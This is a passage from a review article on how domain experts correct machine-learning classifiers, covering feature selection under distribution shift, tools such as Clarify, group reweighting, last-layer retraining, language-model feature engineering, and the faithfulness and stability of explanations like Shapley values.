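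The strict causal selection again did worst. Which of the other two selections did better depended on the algorithm. Leaving out the features that were not even arguably causal lowered the neural network's score by 1.7 points on familiar data and raised it by about half a point on shifted data. Supporters of expert correction would predict this pattern, but the gain is too small to be much evidence for their view. The decision trees did slightly better with all the features, and they were the more accurate model overall.

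Reddy and colleagues attribute the advantage of extra features to hidden factors that affect both the features and the outcome. For example, a state's economic policy affects household income and partly determines whether a household receives food stamps, but it does not appear in the data. A feature that has no influence on the outcome may still be a proxy for such a factor, so deleting it because it is not a cause could remove the model's only information about that factor.

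However, the full set of features does not always perform best. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, studied features that record when and how often staff measured a patient. Experts tend to distrust these features because they reflect how a hospital works as well as how ill the patient is. The HACHI team had objected to a feature based on the mention of a coma score in a child's notes for the same reason. Pike trained models on data from 7,762 intensive-care patients at one institution and measured the models' log loss, a penalty for predicted probabilities that are far from the outcome.

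Adding the measurement patterns lowered the loss by 0.0056 on later patients at the same institution. It raised the loss by 0.0011 on 43,878 patients in 204 other hospitals, but that rise could be due to chance. When every hospital counted equally, the rise was 0.0034 and statistically significant. A clinician who had removed these features would not have made predictions worse in the other hospitals and might have improved them.

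But when the training data came from many hospitals, models made better predictions with the same measurement patterns than without them, both at hospitals outside the training data and at the original institution. This remained true when Pike cut the training set to 7,762 patients, so the variety of hospitals probably mattered more than the number of patients. Collecting more varied data kept the useful part of a suspicious feature, which deleting the feature would have lost.

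Relying on correlations can also go wrong. *CAFE* (2026) tested a program on census data that constructed new features according to how well they correlated with the outcome. In two of three shifts between states or years, its models did worse than models with only the original features. The paper's own system, which uses approximate causal knowledge as a preference, kept 91% to 95% of its performance. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) similarly found causal information most useful as a soft preference. Using it alone as a strict rule for excluding features gave worse results than combining several sources of evidence.

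Developers can also use data from the new place to decide which features to keep. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who has several models, each trained on a different set of features, and a small labelled sample from the place where the model will be used. For linear regression, they prove that the sample needed to choose well between two models grows in inverse proportion to the difference in their errors there, above a minimum that depends on the number of features. If that difference is half as large, the developer needs about twice as many cases. With fewer, no algorithm can reliably get the full benefit of the better model. An expert could propose which features to leave out, and the developer could use the new data to decide whether to accept the proposal, provided the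 hospital or company can get the labels before it has to rely on the model.

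## The case for experts who name the fault and leave the repair to an algorithm

On the third view, experts should describe what is wrong with a classifier and let training fix it. Wu and colleagues found that people who edit a classifier word by word can end up fitting it to the development set, but they may still be good at noticing its faults. For example, a bird-watcher can see that a classifier is classifying birds by the water behind them without knowing how much weight it should give to beak shape. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clarify* that people are often better at identifying errors than at spelling out complex rules. Describing faults also takes less work, because a mostly correct classifier has few.

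### Describing the fault in a sentence

Clarify is a tool for correcting image classifiers in five steps. It uses CLIP, a vision-language model that turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers and gives a picture and its caption similar lists.

1. An algorithm trains a classifier on labelled images in the usual way.
2. The user looks at development images from one class, with the correctly classified ones on the left and the misclassified ones on the right. In one example, a classifier that should tell squares from ovals gets blue squares right and red squares wrong.
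3. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it", here with the word "red".
4. CLIP measures how similar each image is to the phrase, and images above a threshold count as matches. The user sees which images match and a score for how well the phrase separates mistakes from correct predictions, and can try other phrases.
5. The program splits the training images of that class into matches $D_{>}$ and non-matches $D_{\le}$, and retrains the last layer of the classifier to minimise the larger of the two average losses:

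$$\max\bigl(\mathcal{L}(f, D_{>}),\ \mathcal{L}(f, D_{\le})\bigr)$$

The score in the fourth step is $2(a - 0.5)$, where $a$ is the phrase's accuracy at predicting mistakes, with mistakes and correct predictions weighted equally. If a phrase matches 80% of the mistakes and 30% of the correct predictions, $a$ is (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75 and the score is 0.5. In the fifth step, a classifier that relies on blue has a high loss on the red squares, so training must improve its performance on those first, and the user doesn't have to say how.

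Lee and colleagues tested Clarify with 26 online participants, who had some programming experience but no particular knowledge of machine learning. One task used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land. In the other, the classifier had to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which very few of the blond people are men. Participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each task. The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy.

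| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 63.4% / 96.0% | 31.1% / 95.4% |
| Labels only, classes balanced | 48.6% / 95.2% | 65.8% / 93.4% |
| Clarify, average participant | 69.8% / 84.1% | 83.7% / 93.2% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% / 90.7% | 88.8% / 92.9% |
| Group DRO, which uses group labels | 81.3% / 88.1% | 89.2% / 91.8% |

These results are promising for CelebA but mixed for Waterbirds, where the average participant's correction lowered average accuracy by 12 points. The figures also use whichever of each participant's phrases gave the highest worst-group accuracy. Someone using Clarify in practice could not pick that phrase this way, because they would not have the group labels needed to calculate worst-group accuracy. The benefit on Waterbirds was smaller with a larger version of CLIP. Labels alone gave a worst-group accuracy of 79.5%, and a phrase written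 by one of the researchers raised it only to 81.8%.

The researchers also used Clarify themselves on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and described 31 faults that they believe were previously unknown. For example, the classifier recognised sliding doors in buildings but missed all those on cars. After retraining, average accuracy on the affected images rose from 21.1% to 28.7%, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points. However, they measured the gain on the same images in which they had found the faults. There are only 50 such images per class, so the original classifier may have done badly on some groups partly by chance, and a retrained one would then tend to look better.

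A program called Bias-to-Text looks for such faults automatically. It extracts keywords from captions of misclassified images and ranks them by how much better they match those images than correctly classified ones. Its top keywords often just described the class, such as "goat" for bighorn sheep. The original classifier correctly classified 45.2% of the images that these keywords picked out, and retraining lowered this to 44.3%. But the researchers had help from a similar program, which suggested ten keywords for each class, so the comparison favours a person working with a program over a program alone.

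Clarify can only correct faults that a user can describe briefly and CLIP can recognise. Lee and colleagues note that CLIP poorly covers specialised fields such as medical imaging, and these are the fields where an expert would have the most to add.

### Reweighting groups and retraining the last layer

Once someone has named the fault, a developer can label the groups directly instead of relying on CLIP. Group reweighting then gives each group the same total influence on training. With $N$ images in $G$ groups, every image in a group of $n_g$ images gets the weight

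$$w_g = \frac{N}{G\,n_g}.$$

The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images in four groups. *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (Lee, Payani and Chau, 2024) lists the size of each group.

| Group | Images | Weight per image |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.13 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.5 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.4 |

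A classifier that looks only at the background gets 95% of the unweighted images right. With the weights, its accuracy falls to 50%, so it can no longer reach a low training loss by ignoring the bird. Group DRO, the last method in the previous table, has a similar aim but concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Both methods depend heavily on the smallest group, which has only 56 images that a large network could memorise.

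Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that most of the network often needs no repair. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which 95% of the birds had their usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images but 93.7% on images with a plain grey background. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

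Their method replaces only the network's last layer. From a small held-out set with known groups, they take every image from the smallest group and randomly draw the same number from each of the others. They fit a new last layer to each of ten balanced sets drawn this way and average the weights. On the standard Waterbirds data, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. Worst-group accuracy also rose on CelebA, from 46.9% to 88.3%, and on two text tasks, from 65.9% to 74.7% and from 55.6% to 70.1%. Group DRO did about as well but needs group labels for all the training data.

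The results may not carry over fully to medicine. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious features.

### When the pattern has no exceptions

Reweighting needs examples that break the spurious pattern. If the training set had no waterbirds on land, $n_g$ would be zero and no weight could make up for the missing pictures. Reweighting also could not have helped with the biographies in the SHIFT experiment, where every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. Clarify has the same limitation, because a phrase that matches every image in a class leaves no other images in that class for comparison.

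A network may need only a few training images that break a misleading pattern to learn the features that a repair relies on. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half, which determined the label. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images, a new last layer trained on balanced data came close to the best possible accuracy. When the match was perfect, this still worked if the bottom half showed a digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. The network had apparently not learned enough about the cars and trucks, and a new last layer can only use what the earlier layers have learned.

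Developers can sometimes make the missing examples. Kirichenko and colleagues reduced another network's reliance on backgrounds by retraining its last layer on photographs of objects pasted onto random backgrounds, but nobody can make patients this way. Reweighting also requires recorded labels that measure the right outcome, which they don't in the pneumonia case. Giving more weight to patients with asthma would only make the model fit their good survival under intensive care more closely.

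### Saying what is right as well as what is wrong

Another way to avoid group labels is to ask people about individual explanations. For each training image, Lee, Payani and Chau showed crowd workers a saliency map highlighting the parts that most influenced the classifier. For Waterbirds, the workers answered one question: "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?" Training then kept the highlights that two workers approved and moved the classifier's attention away from those both rejected.

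Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 28.4% to 72.3%. With answers for only about 500 of the 4,795 images, accuracy reached 69.7%. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues reached 54.0%, even with exact maps of the irrelevant areas.

Training with only the approved highlights gave a worst-group accuracy of 67.4%, compared with 46.6% for only the rejected ones. This counts against the claim that people need only name the fault, and it fits Tao and Shokri's argument that forbidding wrong reasons does not teach right ones. However, the researchers gave the approved highlights 50 times the weight of the rejected ones, which may explain part of the gap.

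Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, also combine the two kinds of feedback. In their method for classifying film reviews, people mark rationales, the phrases that justify a review's label. A language model replaces 5% of the other words to make new reviews with the same label, much as CAIPI's counterexamples vary an irrelevant feature. After training, a program lists the phrases on which the classifier relies, and people check them for two kinds of error:

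- **False rationales** are phrases that should not count, such as the film title "Soylent Green" in a positive review. The program adds copies with other words in their place, such as "Gang Orange".
- **Missing rationales** are phrases that should count but that the classifier overlooks. The program adds the sentences containing them as separate training examples.

The table gives accuracy on film reviews from the training source and on four shifted test sets.

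| Training data | Film reviews | Tweets | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 reviews | 88.6% | 77.3% | 79.3% | 91.5% | 89.6% |
| 50, plus 350 copies with any words replaced | 89.7% | 79.2% | 78.9% | 91.9% | 89.7% |
| 50, plus 350 copies that keep the rationales | 90.2% | 80.5% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 90.1% |
| 100, plus 700 copies from corrected rationales | 90.8% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 93.2% | 90.5% |
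| 1,707 reviews | 93.2% | 71.2% | 80.2% | 93.7% | 90.3% |

Lu and colleagues emphasise that a few marked reviews can match or beat the full training set on shifted data. The difference is most striking on tweets, but even 50 unmarked reviews beat the full set there by six points. A better measure of the human contribution is the comparison between copies that keep the marked rationales and copies in which any word could change. Keeping the rationales raised accuracy on the shifted sets by 0.4 to 2.4 points, a modest gain given that results often varied by a point or more between training runs. Crowd workers took about three minutes to mark each review, and the researchers checked their marks.

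### Language models in the expert's place

A language model can do part of the expert's job by proposing features, extracting them from text or judging which ones to keep. CAAFE (2023), an early system for tabular data, gives a language model descriptions of the task and the existing features and has it devise new ones over several rounds, as Li, Bansal and colleagues (2026) describe in *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Learning*. *ReToP* (2026) describes other methods that prompt a language model to say whether a feature is relevant and compare the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No".

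The few direct comparisons between experts and algorithms show no clear winner. *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction* (Wang, Vallon and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of features for predicting whether prostate cancer will return within five years. Oncologists and data scientists spent about a year defining the first set and extracting it from doctors' notes. The second came from SNOW, a group of language-model agents that propose features, extract their values, check the results and revise or drop features without human help. The AUC was 0.77 with the experts' features and 0.76 with SNOW's, compared with 0.69 without features from the notes.

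But cancer returned in only 11 of the 147 patients. With so few cases, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.085, so the study can't show that SNOW is as good as the clinicians. SNOW also benefited from their expertise indirectly, since the team designed it after doing the work by hand.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Feature Selection Substantially Enhances Data-Driven Wastewater Treatment Modeling*, found a larger gap when predicting a treatment plant's emissions of nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas. Features chosen with expert knowledge explained 72% of the variation in emissions, and features chosen by language models with access to 520 research articles explained 60%. A network that learned which features to emphasise explained 71%, but it failed to track emissions when water flow was unusually high. Both knowledge-based selections handled these conditions better.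 The expert selection also used the data, because it combined a score for each feature's role in the chemistry with the feature's correlation with emissions. The task was to predict an amount rather than a category, so the study is only indirect evidence about classifiers.

Language models may be more useful as an additional source of proposals than as a replacement for other methods. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of choosing features to predict opioid use disorder. The language model's selection performed less well on its own but added clinically meaningful signals that complemented the other methods. In *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms* (2025), a language model proposed 275 diagnosis codes for filling gaps in health records, and 243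 (88%) were endorsed by at least one clinician. The clinicians rejected some terms that had matched their own original list, so their veto was not infallible.

In Li and colleagues' system, a person occasionally chooses between two proposed features. A language model suggests the features, and a statistical model estimates how much each would help and how uncertain that estimate is. The program asks the person to compare the two leading candidates only when their estimated ranges overlap and the possible gain seems worth the effort. In a study with 31 machine-learning practitioners and students, people who worked this way produced better features in less time than people who told the language model what to create. This supports asking people for simple judgements, although the participants were not experts in the subject of the task, airline passenger satisfaction.

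The larger benchmark in the same paper is weak evidence about human help, because the feedback came from a language model, GPT-4o, rather than a person. With boosted decision trees, the average AUC was 87.4% with or without this feedback. Li and colleagues also kept new features if they raised the score on validation data, so the results may partly reflect chance.

### Whether the language model has seen the data before

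Researchers usually test these methods on public datasets, which may be in the language models' training data along with advice on which features work. Li and colleagues therefore included a company's private dataset. On that dataset, with boosted trees and no feedback, their method beat the best conventional program by 1.6 points of AUC, close to its average lead of 1.8 points across all 13 datasets. This suggests that prior exposure to the data does not explain the whole gain, but one private dataset is not much evidence.

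*Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (2026) gives more reason for caution. The study used language models to make predictions on 18 public datasets that were almost certainly in their training data. On six of these, the researchers replaced exact numbers with labelled tenths, from lowest to highest. The language model's accuracy fell towards chance on the datasets where it had been better than chance. A logistic regression trained on the same tenths lost at most 0.09 in AUC. The language model may have relied on recognising exact values, but it also had the most accuracy to lose on the best-known datasets. The study tested predictions, so a language model could still choose good features for a table it had never seen.

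A developer can check whether a language model is already familiar with a public table before trusting a benchmark that uses it. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) proposes asking the model to complete records from the table or recognise which records exist, and comparing its answers with those of simpler programs.

### The language model's own assumptions

A language model that has never seen the data can still bring in assumptions from its training text. In *LLM4CKD* (2026), several language models ranked features for detecting chronic kidney disease. Their rankings mostly agreed with one another but had little correlation with the ranking from a network trained on patient data. Some put more emphasis on diabetes, anaemia and obesity, which are recognised risk factors but ranked lower in the data. The language models' rankings could be correct for patients elsewhere, as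 a doctor's could. But the agreement between the models is only weak evidence of this, because they may have learned the same associations from similar texts.

It is also hard to find out why a language model prefers a feature. *Identifying Key Predictors of Smoking Cessation Success* used GPT-4.1 to rank survey questions from their descriptions alone and noted that the criteria behind the model's scores are unknown. A doctor can at least explain how a hospital produced a misleading record, and a developer can check that explanation.

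One safeguard is to let the data outweigh the language model. In *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026), a language model scores each feature from 1 to 5, and a statistical model uses the scores as a starting assumption. In a medical application, the scores led the statistical model to select the amount of blood transfused during surgery, which a version without them had left out. But the researchers had also told the language model to give lower scores to artefacts of record-keeping and favour physiological causes. Pike's results on measurement patterns show that such an instruction can reduce accuracy.

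## Does an explanation show which features the model depends on?

Experts who delete features, redraw curves or name faults all start from an explanation, which can mislead them. It may not be faithful to the model. For instance, it might give Graham's name as the main reason for a prediction when the email classifier relied on the word "vacancy". It may also be unstable, ranking the sender first before retraining and the signature first afterward. Even with a faithful and stable explanation, people may miss a fault they did not already suspect.

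### How correlated features share credit

In the invented email example, the sender and the word "posting" each had a Shapley value of 0.12. If an attached file adds another 0.15, whatever else the message contains, its Shapley value is 0.15 and it ranks first, although the sender and "posting" together contribute 0.24. If the expert then deletes the sender, the retrained model's prediction may fall by only 0.04, because "posting" alone raises the probability almost as much as the two together. The pair looks unimportant both in the ranking and after the deletion. Only removing both features at once would show how much the model depends on them.

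The effect grows with the number of related features. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, consider an outcome that depends on one feature with weight $\beta$ and variance 1, in data where all $d$ features are exact copies of one another. The Shapley value of the important feature is then $\beta^2/d$, so with 20 copies it gets a twentieth of the credit. Dropping it costs nothing. For two features with variance 1 and a linear relationship, dropping the first and refitting the model raises the average squared error by

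$$\beta_1^2\,(1-\rho^2),$$

where $\rho$ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, this is less than a fifth of the loss for uncorrelated features.

A feature that has no effect can also receive credit. If the outcome depends only on the second feature and the first is a copy of it, this kind of Shapley value divides the credit equally between them. Versions that replace values in a fixed model can avoid this, but they require running the model on inputs that never occur, such as a message from Graham with someone else's signature.

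### Testing faithfulness by removing features

A simple test of faithfulness is to replace the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the predictions change. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) applied this test to six models that predict whether medical supplies travel by air rather than by truck or ship. The data contained 5,964 shipments and 47 features. Average accuracy ranged from 83.3% for the weakest neural network to 86.8% for a random forest. The study computed explanations in 20 replications, each with a new random split of the data and newly trained models. It then replaced five features with their training averages.

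| Features replaced | Average change in predicted probability | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Top five by Shapley value | 18.3 points | 22.5% |
| Top five by LIME | 16.3 points | 17.8% |
| Five at random | 4.7 points | 5.2% |

An average is an odd replacement for a yes/no feature such as "the destination is Nigeria", and 43 of the 47 features were yes/no. When the researchers drew replacement values from the training data instead, the changes were similar, at 19.3, 17.9 and 5.9 points.

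Both methods clearly find features that the models use. But doing better than a random choice of features is easy here, because most features are indicators for single countries, and 14 of the 38 countries had fewer than 20 shipments. The replacements can also create impossible shipments with two destinations, and a model's response to those is weak evidence of how it treats real ones.

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain in 2019 to get around this problem. The tester removes the features that the explanation ranks highest from all the data, trains a new model and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy is supposed to indicate a better explanation. Many popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking.

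The test's weakness is that the new model can recover the lost information from proxies. If the original classifier relied entirely on the sender and the retrained one does just as well using the signature, the test counts even a faithful explanation as a failure.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) identifies a second problem, caused by negative scores. A patch of fur may be evidence for "cat" but stronger evidence for "dog", so it gets a negative score in a picture of a cat. Removing the highest-scoring parts of every picture leaves the patch in the cat pictures and deletes it from the dog pictures. The patch now occurs only with cats, so the retrained model can use it to recognise them.

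Cai and colleagues therefore keep the highest-ranked features, remove the rest and see how well a retrained model does. In a version that needs less computation, they update only the last layer of the original network, which also keeps the test closer to the model that the explanation describes. On three small image datasets, all three attribution methods scored worse than random in the original test. Integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the actual one, consistently ranked first in the new tests.

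The researchers count this in the tests' favour because theory predicts that ranking, which is somewhat circular. However, the tests can also contradict the theory. On SwinT, a larger image model, integrated gradients did barely better than chance, possibly because effects cancel out. If a model's output is $(x_1-x_2)^2$, then at $x_1=x_2=1$, compared with a starting point of zero, an expert using integrated gradients would see a score of 0 for both features, even though they are the only features the output depends on. The Shapley value also gives both a score of 0, because the first feature added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second lowers it back to 0.

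Another approach is to improve the model's answers on the altered inputs. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found that models give unreliable probabilities when an explanation program replaces some of their features. A calibrated model that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Their method, ReCalX, restores calibration by rescaling the model's raw scores $z_k$ for each class $k$:

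$$\hat p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T_b)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T_b)}$$

$T_b$ depends on the share of features the program has replaced. A higher value makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which class is most probable. Adjusting the probabilities with $T_b$ cut the largest calibration error from 0.153 to 0.016 for a simple neural network on the Electricity dataset. Ordinary calibration, which uses only unaltered inputs, raised it to 0.166.

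The corrected explanations also did better in remove-and-retrain tests. On the electricity data, removing their top three features raised the retrained model's loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the original ranking. Given the weakness of such tests, this mainly shows that the corrected ranking found features that were harder to replace. It is less clear that the ranking describes the original model better, but someone about to delete features and retrain may find it more useful to know which features are hard to replace.

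### Whether the ranking survives retraining

An explanation can be faithful to one model and still mislead an expert about another. In the freight study, Balfaqih and Arief compared the Shapley feature rankings for all 190 pairs of replications. The rank correlation across all 47 features averaged 0.917 for logistic regression and between 0.76 and 0.79 for the two tree ensembles. The ensembles' correlations were lower largely because unimportant features changed places at the bottom of the rankings.

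Experts mostly look at the top of a feature list. The researchers compared top-five lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. The similarity was 0.80 for boosted trees and 0.76 for the random forest, so two lists from the same algorithm usually shared four or five features. For the smallest neural network it was 0.38, or between two and three shared features.

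Different kinds of model agreed less. Even when the rankings were averaged over all replications, the mean similarity between two models' top-five lists was 0.44, or about three shared features. One pair of models shared only one feature and another shared all five. Logistic regression relied heavily on destinations and product groups, while the tree ensembles relied more on quantity, price and weight. A logistics specialist who objected to the use of destinations would therefore find much more to correct in one model than in another of similar accuracy.

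Some of this instability is unavoidable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are correlated, no ranking can always be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning without ties. For example, if income and debt ratio carry nearly the same information, some good models rely more on income and others on debt ratio. Unless it ties the two features, a faithful ranking must put income first for some models and debt ratio first for others, so the order can change when the model is retrained.

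The algorithm affects how unevenly a model divides credit between such a pair. In an idealised version of boosted trees, the feature the algorithm picks first gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as much credit as the other, or about five times at a correlation of 0.9. Lasso, a linear method that favours zero weights, gives all the credit to one feature, while random forests divide it more evenly. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

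One recommendation is to average the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and report ties where the order of the features is unclear. The average doesn't describe the particular model in use, which could be a problem for someone auditing that model's decisions. This matters less in a correction loop, because the algorithm is about to train a new model and the expert needs to know which features the new model might use.

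Switching to another type of model can change the explanation even if every prediction stays the same. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons between models across 24 datasets. Among models with identical predictions, the rank correlation between attributions was below 0.5 in 35.4% of cases. Attributions differed most between tree-based and linear models. In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from the average, while in a tree it can also depend on the values of other features. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), even neural networks of the same type with nearly identical performance sometimes relied on different features, and their random starting weights often had a strong influence.

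### Finding a fault that nobody suspected

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal faults that the user is not looking for. They trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a false clue to one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They called a model faulty if adding the clue to images from other classes changed its prediction to the marked class more than 85% of the time, and normal if this happened at most 10% of the time.

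When the researchers knew about the tag and chose pictures that contained it, the attributions of faulty models highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal explanation ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 depending on the method, where 1 is a perfect match. But the attributions of normal models, which did not use the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an expert could easily have tried to correct a fault that those models did not have. The methods were poor at showing the blur even when the researchers knew about it.

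Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four attribution methods produced explanations that were only weakly similar between faulty and normal models, with similarity scores from 0.35 to 0.39. The fault therefore affected the explanations even when the tag was absent, but an engineer with only one model has no normal model to compare it with.

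The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some knew that the model might rely on a false clue. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
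|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, explanations made people somewhat less confident in the faulty model but did not lead them to reject it. The only group to reject it had both a warning and scores for named concepts, and such scores can reveal a false clue only if someone has included it among the concepts. The students in Ribeiro and colleagues' husky experiment did much better, probably because the snow was plainly visible in the pictures. Adebayo and colleagues tested only image models, and an irrelevant feature with a name, such as a patient's ID number, may be easier to spot than a slight blur.

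Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models for each of three false clues in pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a second classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model was faulty. It was right 71% to 89% of the time on models not used in its training, compared with 50% for guessing. However, its training examples came from 70 models with exactly the same fault. An expert facing an unknown fault has no such examples, so the result does not show that anyone could have found the fault.

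Later attempts to automate the search have had mixed success. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, used SpRAy, which clusters similar attribution maps so that a person can spot a suspicious pattern. It produced no usable clusters for four of nine dataset versions, and some of the others required so much tuning that a user unaware of the fault might not have found it. Correcting the model often worked once the fault was known. In one set of tissue images, colour showed which hospital an image came from and was strongly correlated with cancer in the training data. With correct hospital labels, one correction method raised the average accuracy across the four groups from 55.3% to 81.3%, but SpRAy could not supply usable labels for that dataset.

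Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes had more success with sound in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026). Their program isolates the parts of recordings that explain a classifier's decisions, has audio-language models describe them, and uses a language model to find recurring concepts. It reliably exposed planted faults, such as a classifier's use of laughter to recognise applause. The user doesn't have to suspect laughter beforehand, but still has to judge whether it is a legitimate clue.

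### Correcting where a model looks

A better-looking explanation after a correction does not prove that the model has improved, even when the earlier explanation exposed a fault. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks on chest X-rays with misleading correlations. In one task, detecting an enlarged heart, 90% of the sick patients in the training data came from one of two image collections. In the other, detecting pneumonia, 90% of the sick patients were X-rayed from one of two angles. The test data reversed both patterns.

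The researchers marked the relevant part of each image and tried several ways of making the network ignore the rest. They marked a circle that excluded the image edges for the heart task, and boxes around the signs of disease for pneumonia. They measured AUC on the shifted test set and how much the marked area overlapped with the strongest attributions, where an overlap of 1 is a perfect match. The table gives results for ordinary training and four of the corrections.

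| Training | Heart: AUC / overlap | Pneumonia: AUC / overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.05 |
| Pixels outside the marked area shuffled | 0.77 / 0.38 | 0.56 / 0.08 |
| Penalty if shuffling changes the internal representation | 0.73 / 0.58 | 0.68 / 0.02 |
| Penalty on gradients outside the area (GradMask) | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.49 / 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 / 0.33 | 0.21 / 0.05 |

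In the pneumonia task, the model that performed best had the worst overlap. GradMask improved the overlap but left the model no better than guessing. On artificial images with a false clue in one corner, however, accuracy and overlap improved together.

The study does not establish why overlap with the marked area did not track performance on real X-rays. A misleading pattern may lie inside the marked area, or the attributions may be a poor guide to what the network uses. The second possibility deserves attention because a network trained on pneumonia data without the misleading correlation reached an AUC of 0.76 with an overlap of only 0.10. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small samples and large shifts. Still, their results are a good reason to judge a correction by its performance on shifted data, regardless of how the new explanation looks.

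### Models that people can read directly

Some of these problems disappear if the model needs no separate explanation. In a generalized additive model, the curve for asthma is the calculation the model performs, so it cannot misrepresent the model. An expert can also review all the curves, as Caruana and colleagues did, instead of relying on a program to pick revealing cases. This is practical with a few dozen features but much harder when the features are thousands of words.

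Correlated features still share effects, however. Suppose that every patient with asthma has an inhaler prescription and nobody else does, and that the model lowers the log-odds of death by 0.6 for these patients. These three models make identical predictions for all of them:

| | Asthma | Inhaler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Model B | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Model C | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

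A doctor who reads Model A will see the fault at once. In Model B the fault looks half as serious, and deleting the asthma term removes only half of it. Model C appears consistent with medical knowledge because its asthma term raises the predicted risk, but it still gives patients with asthma the same low score as Models A and B do. Setting that term to zero would lower their predicted risk even further.

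The choice between such models depends on the training algorithm. A penalty on squared weights favours Model B, while Lasso's penalty on absolute weights is the same for A and B. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider the weight a clear measure of importance in a linear model, and propose importance measures that remove the influence of correlation. They call removing it a "Faustian bargain" because doing so introduces other biases. If almost everyone with asthma has an inhaler, any estimate of their separate effects depends on the few patients who have one without the other. An expert who wants to correct the effect of asthma therefore has to examine the two curves together and, if necessary, edit both.

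## When does removing a feature help under changed conditions?

An expert who reads an explanation correctly and removes a spurious feature can still make the model worse. Whether removal helps depends on how the algorithm uses the remaining features and on how the new cases differ from the old ones.

### How removing a spurious feature can hurt

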